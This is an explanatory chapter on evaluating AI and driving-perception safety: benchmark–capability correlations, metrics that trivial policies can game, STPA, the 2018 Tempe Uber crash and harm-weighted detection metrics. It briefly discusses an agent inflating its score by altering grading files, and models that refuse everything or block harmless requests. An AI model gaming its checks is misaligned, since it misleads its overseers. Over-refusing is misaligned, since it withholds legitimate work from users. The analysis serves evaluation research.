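Several safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. Both figures are higher than the average correlation among the capability tests themselves, which was 0.68. On other safety benchmarks, more capable models tended to score lower. The correlation was between −0.28 and −0.43 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, −0.67 for avoiding sycophancy, or repeating the user's preferred answer, and between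 −0.81 and −0.88 for lacking knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability.

The choice of metric can change what a benchmark score shows about safety. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Suppose model A always states 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, while model B always states 100 percent and is right 95 percent of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident, but B gets the better Brier score, 0.05 against 0.09, because the score also rewards accuracy. Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, against 0.20 for a measure of calibration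 error alone. The Brier score would therefore mislead an engineer who wants the detector to warn the driver when it is unsure.

A high correlation with capability is a problem for anyone funding safety research, because the score would probably have risen without the research. It matters less to an engineer choosing a model, because patients benefit if a more capable model gives them fewer false answers, whatever the reason. But the engineer learns little from the TruthfulQA score that she could not have guessed from a general knowledge test, and the same gain in capability may have made another hazard worse.

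Later studies mostly agree that the result depends on the benchmark. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks after checking for problems. They reasoned that two bias tests should rank models similarly and correlate more with each other than with reasoning tests. Safety benchmarks often failed this check. Many correlations between refusal tests, and between bias tests, were close to zero or negative.

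Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. A typical item reads: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. They also found that a test's format could affect how models ranked more than its subject did. Benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models similarly, whatever the benchmarks were meant to measure.

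When benchmarks disagree, a supplier can change how safe a model appears by choosing which one to quote. Disagreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because, as Desai and colleagues point out, "bias" may cover several unrelated things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three separate abilities behind eight safety benchmarks in a study of 134 models. Scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests were strongly correlated (0.89), but both were negatively correlated with scores on a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful.

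The results of two other studies are compatible with those of Ren and colleagues, though they might seem to contradict them. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a model's general ability and its tendency to behave unsafely, and one of the most capable models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was among the worst. This fits fairly well with Ren and colleagues' finding that knowledge of ethics rose with capability while good behaviour did not. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model's general knowledge score was higher (a correlation of −0.47), but the correlation almost vanished (−0.03) after the researchers adjusted for the average of each model and each language. That adjustment also removes the differences between models, which Ren and colleagues had measured. The remaining correlation shows only that a model with unusually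 good knowledge in one language is not unusually safe in that language.

All such correlations depend on which models the researchers tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Two safety scores showed a clear trade-off among seven models (−0.64), but none among 18 (+0.02). The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the panel grew from 21 models to 40. A correlation of 0.8 among 26 models would probably remain strong with a different panel, but the figures of about −0.3 for some jailbreak tests could well be noise.

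### Scores earned without the property

Wang and colleagues also found a way to do well on a safety benchmark with no judgement at all. R-Judge gives a model 571 records of what AI agents did and asks whether each is safe. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision P, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall R, the share of unsafe records that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

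Unsafe records make up 52.7 percent of the total. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models compared scored lower than this, even though they could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97 percent of the safe records, but its F1 was only 0.702. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would have given the program that always answers "unsafe" a score of 0.5, the same as guessing.

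A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a refusal benchmark. Before trusting any safety score, an engineer can calculate what a trivial policy would score, such as always refusing, always answering "unsafe" or doing nothing. The supplier should also report both how often the model allows harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones, since a model that blocks every harmless request is useless and people will probably switch it off.

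Incompetence can look like safety too. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the comparison, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that recognised only 4 percent of R-Judge's safe records as safe, had the best AgentHarm score among 18 models. The score doesn't show whether the model refused the harmful tasks or was unable to finish them. If it was unable, a more capable successor could be much more dangerous.

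Developers can also raise a score by accident, when test questions end up in the training data. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one benchmark developer considers a test prompt valid only until he shares it with someone, and that he estimates an expiry date for each data set he publishes. An agent can also inflate its own score if it can alter the files or programs used to grade it. Evaluators should keep the scoring program inaccessible to the agent and read a sample of what the agent did, especially when its score is surprisingly good.

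### How practitioners use scores

People who put models into products already seem to know much of this. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy about how they use benchmarks. Nearly everyone found them helpful for comparing models or checking whether a new version was worse. In research, a better score was often enough to count as success. People in product and policy work wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and they rarely thought they could learn this from a benchmark.

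In general, a low score could be enough reason to stop a model, but a high score was not enough to release it. One interviewee called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, although another had never seen anyone make a critical decision because of a benchmark. A developer who worked on safety features said he got very nervous when colleagues called a model "launchable" because of its score. A researcher on medical models reported that results on multiple-choice questions did not carry over well to clinical use. Another engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not much help in judging which of two people is healthier.

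Li and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university. The four in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate the safety of their own companies' systems. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The developers often did not know whether anyone used their published benchmarks, and only one of the five kept his up to date. One worried that benchmarks give companies a false sense of safety. Another described how hard it was to get even clinical psychiatrists to agree on which answers were harmful, which suggests that some safety scores are uncertain partly because experts disagree about how to label the answers.

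Both samples are small. Hardy and colleagues spoke only to people in the United States, 16 of them men, and Li and colleagues found their five interviewees mainly through their own contacts and social media. The interviews therefore cannot show how common these practices are. Still, benchmark developers have some reason to defend their work, so their doubts deserve attention. The private evaluations they prefer may suit the product better, but outsiders usually cannot check them, which is a serious drawback for a regulator or a customer.

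### What a good score can support

A good score can support a narrow claim, and results from other tests can strengthen that support. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that models with good AgentHarm scores also tended to resist a separate set of jailbreak prompts (a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, with a wide interval from 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so this is some evidence that AgentHarm measures it. The result is not evidence about whether the same agent would delete the wrong files by mistake.

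A model's failure rate on a benchmark can be lower or higher than its failure rate in use, so engineers have to compare the test with the intended use before they know in which direction to correct. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the benchmark rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, which is sensible when the test is easier than real life. But testers often choose prompts because they are difficult, and a model may fail on those far more often than on ordinary queries.

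The pedestrian detector's supplier could accurately report that the detector mislabelled 3 percent of 10,000 photographs from certain cities, including 24 of the 200 (12 percent) taken on wet streets at night. The car maker could use that report to compare the detector with a rival on the same photographs, or to check that a software update had not made it worse. It could not infer how often the car will hit someone, which also depends on distances, speeds and brakes. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate on wet streets at night runs from about 8 to 17 percent, and even 8 percent might be reason enough to exclude those conditions from the car's operational domain until the engineers have a better detector or another safeguard.

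## Deriving requirements for a learned component from hazards

The car maker could judge its supplier's score because it already required the detector to find anyone on a crossing from 45 metres away. To derive such a requirement, engineers list the losses they want to prevent, identify the hazards that could lead to them, write a safety constraint for each hazard, and then divide each constraint into requirements on the components.

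For the car, one loss is the death of a pedestrian. A hazard that could lead to it is that the car is too close to a person in its path to stop. The safety constraint reverses the hazard: the car must always be able to stop before it reaches a person in its path. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. For the earlier example of a wet road at 60 km/h, d is 43 metres, and a small margin makes it 45. But a better detector is only one way to satisfy the constraint. With a detector that works from 40 metres, the car could satisfy it by driving no faster than 57 km/h on wet roads. Engineers who begin with the detector may never notice that option.

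### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a systematic, four-step method for deriving requirements from hazards. It treats safety as a control problem, so analysts look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for people using the method on a real project for the first time.

Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis. They draw a boundary around the system and list the losses and hazards. The boundary matters because if they leave out the driver, they probably won't ask what the driver needs to know.

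Next they model the control structure by diagramming who or what controls what. A controller can be a computer, a person or a company department. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes how a controller sends control actions and receives feedback, which it uses to form a process model, meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls. A control algorithm then selects actions that suit those beliefs. In a self-driving test car, the software controls the brakes, a human operator supervises the software, and managers supervise the operator.

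The third step is to identify unsafe control actions. Analysts ask whether each action would be hazardous if the controller omitted it, provided it, provided it at the wrong time, continued it for too long, or stopped it too soon. For braking, the unsafe actions might include not braking for a person in the road, braking hard with a truck close behind, braking a second too late, and releasing the brakes before the person has left the lane.

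Finally, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Thomas uses the example of a spacecraft landing on its legs. The legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer then switches off the thruster, and the craft crashes even though no part has broken. The missing requirement might be that the computer must ignore touchdown signals until the legs have finished unfolding.

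Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the components instead. Analysts list the ways each one can fail and trace the effects. For a pedestrian detector, they would list a missed person and a false detection, and work out what the car would do in each case. This suits learned components quite well, since they often make mistakes. But FMEA can miss hazards that arise without a component failure. An analyst who considers a broken touchdown sensor on the lander may not consider how a working sensor responds when the legs vibrate.

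Thomas (2020), *STPA Introduction*, lists causes that STPA can help anticipate, including human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems. Thomas helped write the handbook, so he is an advocate of the method. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends combining forward analyses such as FMEA with analyses that work backwards from hazards, and it warns that no technique guarantees finding every hazard. STPA also relies on the analyst's imagination. Thomas (2025), *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, describes a more formal version of the last step, whose goals include helping new practitioners who get stuck and giving reviewers a way to find gaps.

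### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the vehicle with experimental self-driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

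| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
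| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car was travelling at about 72 km/h (45 mph) and was roughly 107 metres away when its radar first detected the pedestrian. Within the software's braking limits, stopping from that speed takes about 42 metres. The sensors had therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop, but the software did not determine that she was crossing.

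The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the car's software predicted paths. The software combined an object's likely goal with its earlier positions. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to continue along the lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was moving towards the car's lane.

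The designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only while it continuously labelled the person a pedestrian, and it never labelled the woman as one.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond set limits, the software waited one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to lessen the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at about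 63 km/h.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided it or slowed significantly.

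That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and react in time. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. After giving operators a tablet that made recording events easier, it removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The division employed over 1,000 people but had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

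The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when they are rare. The operator's distraction was therefore a hazard that Uber could have planned for.

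### Constraints that an analysis could have produced

An STPA of the test programme would have treated the software, the operator and the managers as controllers, and might have produced the constraints below. A detection benchmark here means a set of labelled street images and a score for how well a model finds and names the objects in them.

| Constraint | Would a detection benchmark have tested it? |
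|---|---|
| The detector must recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night, early enough for the car to stop. | Partly, if the images included such people and recorded their distance |
| The software must allow for people crossing anywhere on the road. | No |
| A change of label must not erase an object's earlier positions. | No |
| The car must slow down when it cannot tell what an object near its path is. | No |
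| The car must brake in an emergency even if it can only reduce the impact. | No |
| Uber must not disable the factory braking without an equally capable replacement. | No |
| The car must warn the operator early enough for her to act. | No |
| Managers must detect and correct an inattentive operator before an emergency. | No |

Engineers could set the detector's required range by adding the 20 metres travelled at 72 km/h during one second of confirming the hazard to the 42 metres needed for braking. The detector would then have to recognise the person from about 62 metres away.

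A better detector might well have saved the pedestrian's life. If it had labelled her correctly and consistently, the software could have predicted her path from her movement. But several of the other changes could also have saved her, even with the same faulty labels. A benchmark for tracking objects through video might have exposed the changing labels. It would not have shown that the software discarded her earlier positions each time her label changed, because that happened in the path prediction.

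### Could Uber have known beforehand?

Anyone who knows how an accident happened can write a constraint that would have prevented it, so it is fairer to ask which constraints the company could have written from what it knew in early 2018.

The company knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its operator training used motorised dummies on a closed track to simulate jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on public roads. The risks of relying on one operator were also predictable. Researchers had studied inattention to automation for decades, and the NTSB had reported in 2017 that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to a fatal crash in Florida.

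The erased positions were probably harder to foresee because the fault arose from how labelling and path prediction worked together, and either part could look reasonable in isolation. Someone following STPA's last step might have asked what happens when the software keeps relabelling an object, though this isn't guaranteed. Uber's cars had also driven the route about 50,000 times, and the stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years. Both facts could easily have reassured managers.

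It is also easy, in hindsight, to forget that a safeguard can have drawbacks. Before the crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say that needless braking caused these, but they are a reason Uber might have been cautious about sudden stops. A competent analysis would therefore also have included a constraint against braking hard for no reason. Uber later removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so this result is little evidence of whether the change would have worked at 72 km/h.

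### Training data as a specification

Suppose the engineers require the detector to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night from 60 metres. In ordinary software, a programmer could turn a requirement into explicit rules, such as braking whenever the distance to an obstacle falls below a calculated value, but nobody can write rules for identifying a person from patterns of pixels.

Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, conclude that formal design specification is generally not feasible for learned models, because these models learn their task from examples. They cite an analysis of car software that found about 40 percent of software safety methods do not apply to machine learning. Developers can instead specify the training data, but it describes the desired behaviour only partly.

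Training examples can fall far short of specifying what developers intend. The National Academies committee describes a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but had learned to rely on snow in the background. Relying on snow was consistent with the examples, and no written rule excluded it. The committee adds that developers can never collect every possible input, so they have to assume that the model will behave sensibly on inputs between its training examples.

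Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose treating the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developers usually collect one pool of data and split it, so anything missing from the pool is missing from both parts. Under this proposal, the developer and the customer would first agree on the conditions that the test data must represent. In their example, 40 percent of scenes are in fine weather by day, 30 percent in fine weather at night, 20 percent in rain by day and 10 percent in rain at night. The required performance depends on the condition, and the model must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians by day and 85 percent at night.

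These numbers are only illustrative, and a car whose detector missed 15 percent of pedestrians at night would have to rely heavily on its other safeguards. Test data that matches real conditions will also contain few examples of rare events. If one scene in 10,000 shows someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, a representative set of 10,000 photographs will contain about one such scene. Engineers therefore have to collect extra examples of dangerous cases, which they can do only if they have already listed those cases.

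### Scenario catalogues and learning curves

The National Academies committee's proposal begins with such a list. Designers divide the operational domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk or merging onto an expressway. A scenario may also specify the weather, parked vehicles and nearby cyclists. The designers then state how much training data each learned component needs for each scenario and how that data must vary.

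To estimate how much data a component needs, engineers collect some, train the component and plot its accuracy against the number of examples, a plot called a learning curve. Suppose a detector misses 16 percent of people pushing bicycles at night after training on 1,000 examples, and 8 percent after 4,000. If every fourfold increase in data continues to halve the error, reaching a miss rate of 1 percent will take 256,000 examples, and reaching 0.1 percent will take about 26 million.

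The designers use this estimate to set an accuracy target, which, according to the committee, reflects a trade-off between the cost of data, the remaining error rate, and the cost and complexity of handling errors elsewhere in the system. The team might settle for a 1 percent error rate and add a radar or lower the speed limit at night. The hazard analysis determines how much risk the whole car may carry. If the accuracy the team can afford, based on the learning curve, isn't enough to stay within that limit, other safeguards have to make up the difference.

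Such extrapolations are fragile. A curve based on a few thousand examples may flatten long before 256,000, perhaps because some images have wrong labels or because a dark figure at 60 metres is too faint for the camera to distinguish. More data of the same kind will not solve either problem, though better labelling or a better sensor might.

Designers also need data for two kinds of alarm. One must recognise when the car has left its operational domain, so the committee suggests collecting examples of all the ways this could happen. The other must recognise unfamiliar objects. This is harder to specify because once a team has collected examples of an unfamiliar object, it will usually want to train the detector on them, which makes the object familiar. As a partial solution, designers can list ways objects might vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles, and collect or generate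 examples of each kind of variation.

### How complete can a catalogue be?

A catalogue for a warehouse robot may come fairly close to covering its surroundings, but a car meets far more variety. Ten attributes, such as weather, lighting and type of road, with five possible values each already give nearly 10 million combinations. Kuwajima and colleagues point to CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of computer vision risks with 1,469 manually added entries. It could serve as a checklist for test data, but testing the combinations systematically remains a problem.

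One way to reduce the work is to cover every combination of a few attributes at a time instead of all ten. Ten attributes have only 1,125 pairs of values, and each photograph covers 45 of them. However, a test set that covers every pair could still lack a photograph that combines darkness, a pushed bicycle and no crosswalk, as in Tempe.

Methods that combine attributes cannot add an attribute that nobody thought of. The National Academies committee calls roads and hospitals open worlds, where a system will meet new kinds of vehicle or disease even inside its operational domain. Engineers can test an alarm for unfamiliar objects by withholding some known objects from training, but the result is valid only if the withheld objects resemble future surprises. The committee concludes that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. It suggests having several teams write requirements independently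 and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. This should catch individual oversights, though teams with similar backgrounds may all miss the same thing.

But even a hasty catalogue of hazards would probably have included people crossing away from crosswalks, as the pedestrian in Tempe did, since Uber was already training its operators to watch for them. The company had no dedicated safety manager to make sure that the path-prediction software allowed for them too.

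## Choosing component metrics that track harm

Once engineers know what they need from a learned component, they choose a metric for comparing candidates. Average accuracy counts every error the same, so it can rank candidates in the wrong order when most test objects are fairly harmless to miss.

### Two detectors

In a hypothetical test set, 99 percent of the objects are distant vehicles and 1 percent are pedestrians close to the car at night.

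| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Distant vehicles missed | 2% | 4% |
| Nearby night-time pedestrians missed | 20% | 2% |
| Average miss rate | 2.18% | 3.98% |
| Expected harm per object | 2.02 | 0.24 |

Detector A would win on a leaderboard. But suppose that missing one of the pedestrians is 1,000 times as harmful as missing a distant vehicle. The expected harm per object is then

H = Σ pₛ mₛ wₛ

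where pₛ is the share of objects in category s, mₛ the detector's miss rate for them and wₛ the harm of a miss. For A this is 0.99 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.20 × 1,000, or about 2.02. For B it is about 0.24, so B is roughly eight times safer by this measure.

Although the weight of 1,000 is made up, engineers often don't need an exact weight to choose between two components. B has the lower expected harm whenever the weight is above 11, so people who disagree about whether it should be 100 or 10,000 will still choose B. The same check works for frequency. With a weight of 1,000, B is better as long as at least one object in about 9,000 is a nearby pedestrian at night. The National Academies committee would like training methods to account for this uncertainty by keeping risk below the tolerable level over a range of scenario frequencies.

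A harm-weighted score is also noisier than an average. If only 100 of the 10,000 objects in a test set are pedestrians and B misses two of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its pedestrian miss rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 percent, so B's expected harm could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.74. The 9,900 vehicles barely affect the result, so a scenario catalogue with extra examples of the dangerous cases would also make the score more precise.

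The example leaves out false alarms, which would need their own weights. Its categories are also crude, since a pedestrian near the car may be behind it and walking away.

### How much an error changes the plan

Planner-centric metrics measure how much a detection error changes the path the car would plan, so they don't rely on fixed categories. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) propose one such metric, PKL. They trained a neural network to plan paths using about 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. The network receives a map and the objects around the car during the last two seconds. It divides the surroundings into 30-centimetre squares and estimates how likely the car is to be in each one at quarter-second intervals over roughly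 the next four seconds.

To score a detector, they run the network once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. They then compare the two sets of probabilities at each moment using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects, and Q(x) is the probability of x given the detected ones. PKL is the sum of the divergences between P and Q over the planning period, and it is zero for a perfect detector.

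A simple planner might only be able to stop or drive on. With a pedestrian ahead, it stops with probability 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian, this drops to 0.1, and the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln (1/9), or about 1.76. Missing a parked car in a side street might lower the probability of stopping from 0.9 to 0.89, which gives a divergence of about 0.0005. The divergence differs between the two errors without anyone having to assign a weight to either object.

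Philion and colleagues tested this by deleting five vehicles at a time from the true detections. PKL got worse when the deleted vehicles were closer or faster. The nuScenes Detection Score, a standard metric they used for comparison, stayed about the same. They also showed online workers pairs of flawed detections and asked which was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL rather than the standard score in 79 percent of 730 answers.

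That percentage does not show how often PKL is right in general, because the researchers chose the 75 scenes where the two metrics disagreed. Some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task. Agreement with a layperson's idea of danger is also weaker evidence than a count of collisions.

PKL also measures how much the plan changes rather than how much harm results. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and the probability of stopping rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is again 1.76. The metric therefore penalizes a needless stop as much as a failure to stop for a person. An engineer who considers one much worse has to add the harm weights back in.

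PKL's largest weakness is that it depends on one planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another planner-centric method, warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. A bad planner can also hide a bad detector. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A planner with the same flaw might choose nearly the same path whether or not the detector found such a person, and PKL would then score the miss as harmless.

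### Do standard scores predict collisions?

One way to check any of these metrics is to put many detectors into the same simulated car and count its collisions. This is a closed-loop test, in which each decision affects what the car meets next. Schreier, Renz and colleagues did this in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They trained eight detector designs, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and tested the resulting 16 detectors on 36 simulated routes with dense traffic.

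Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report similar correlations from their earlier simulations. They also test a score that penalises two dangerous errors: placing an object farther away than it is, and leaving part of it uncovered as seen from the car. For a truck 10 metres away, standard metrics may give the same score to a cautious estimate of 8 metres and a dangerous estimate of 12 metres.

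| Metric | Correlation with collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Correlation with collisions, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision, nearer objects weighted more | 0.96 | |
| Average change in planned path | 0.77 | |
| nuScenes score combined with the safety score | | 0.93 |

Average precision summarises how many real objects a detector finds and how many of its reports are false. The nuScenes score combines a version of it with measures of how accurately the detector estimates position, size, heading and speed. The correlations are absolute values, so a higher number means a closer relationship.

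These results support standard scores more than the two-detector example might suggest. They also weaken the case for planner-centric metrics, since the average change in planned path predicted collisions less well than average precision did. However, Schreier and colleagues measured this change as the distance between two planned paths and did not test PKL itself. Part of the difference between the correlations of 0.91 and 0.77 could also be chance, since with only 16 detectors their 95 percent intervals run from about 0.75 to 0.97 and from about 0.44 to 0.92.

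Half of the 16 detectors were only half trained, which probably also strengthens the correlation between standard scores and collisions. A detector that is worse at everything will have a lower average score on any metric and more collisions. Detectors A and B are harder to compare because each is better at something, and a high correlation across a mixed group is little help in judging which is safer. Schreier and colleagues used one planner throughout and caution against generalising to others.

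The study still supports using standard scores for a first selection. Calculating the scores took about four minutes per detector, compared with three days for the simulated drives. Giving nearer objects more weight made the scores better at predicting collisions but worse at predicting overall driving quality, because it favoured cautious cars that completed less of their routes.

A correlation does not give the number of collisions either. Liao and colleagues estimate how many collisions a busy junction would avoid if roadside sensors helped the cars. They assume a correlation of −0.8 between detection score and collisions, and a typical spread of 5 points in the score. They calculate that a gain of 7.5 points would then reduce collisions from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. If the spread were 10 points, the same formula would give half that reduction. With the 5-point spread, a gain of 15 points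 would prevent about 5.6 collisions a year, which is more than the 5.48 that occur. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong, and the estimate should carry almost no weight in a safety case.

### From a confusion matrix to a system requirement

Modeling what the car does after each error is more reliable. A confusion matrix lists how often a detector gives each label to each kind of object. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) use one to calculate the probability that a car meets a stated requirement.

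The car drives along a road of 65 cells. If a pedestrian is standing on the sidewalk beside cell 57, the car must stop in cell 56. The detector is deliberately poor. Out of 15 observations of a pedestrian, it reports a pedestrian 10 times, another object twice and an empty sidewalk 3 times. The controller acts on whatever label it receives. It prepares to stop for a pedestrian, slows to one cell per step for another object, and speeds up for an empty sidewalk. The car can change its speed by only one cell per step.

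The researchers list every combination of position and speed. For each one, they work out where the car would go next after each possible label, and they take the probability of that move from the confusion matrix. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A standard program then calculates the probability that the car stops where it should.

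A car that starts at ten cells per step can stop in time only if it slows down at each of ten steps. During the first nine, "pedestrian" and "other object" both slow it, so it has a 12 in 15 chance each time. The last label must be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping correctly is therefore

(12/15)⁹ × (10/15) ≈ 0.089

The paper gives 0.895, which is ten times too high by its own formula. If the car never goes faster than one cell per step, it needs only one correct label at the right moment, so by the same reasoning its probability of stopping correctly is 10/15, or about 0.67. With the same detector, the slower car is more than seven times as likely to stop correctly.

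Badithela and colleagues also require the car not to stop when there is no pedestrian. Making the detector report pedestrians more readily helps with the other requirement but hurts this one, so neither recall (the share of pedestrians found) nor precision (the share of reports that are correct) is a sufficient target.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes errors in successive images are independent. A detector that misses a dark figure in one image will probably miss it in the next. This can make the method too optimistic. Suppose a car needs to detect a pedestrian in at least one of three images, and the detector misses 20 percent of the time. If errors were independent, it would miss the pedestrian in all three images in only 0.8 percent of cases. If errors persisted completely, it would do so in 20 percent of cases. The assumption can also make the method too pessimistic. If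 the first label always persisted, the fast car in the example would stop correctly with probability 0.67, not 0.089. Engineers therefore need to measure errors over whole sequences of images. The model also assumes that the pedestrian never moves.

Another problem is that a single confusion matrix averages over all distances. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection* (2023) proposes using a separate matrix for each distance band. It also proposes a metric that records only whether the detector found at least one pedestrian in a band, since a car should stop for a group even if the detector misses one person in it. Both gave less pessimistic estimates than the ordinary matrix.

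The calculation also works in reverse, which is probably more useful to someone writing requirements. *Pacti* (2023), which describes a software tool for system design, starts with the required probability for the whole system and finds limits for the detector's confusion matrix. Suppose a car must stop correctly 999 times in 1,000, and one wrong label among ten would prevent a correct stop. If errors are independent, each label must be right about 99.99 percent of the time. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) addresses the same problem for aircraft, using 10,000 simulated encounters for each candidate level of detection performance to find which levels keep the collision risk acceptable.

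### Training against the costly errors

Harm can enter training as well as evaluation. For *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) added a risk term to the quantity that training minimises:

L_R = L(s, ŝ) + λρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here s is the true state, ŝ is the component's estimate, and L is the ordinary training loss. The risk function ρ estimates how much future harm follows when the component outputs ŝ in state s, given the controller that will act on that estimate. The number λ sets how strongly training avoids risky errors. For a conservative estimate, ρ can average only the worst outcomes instead of all of them.

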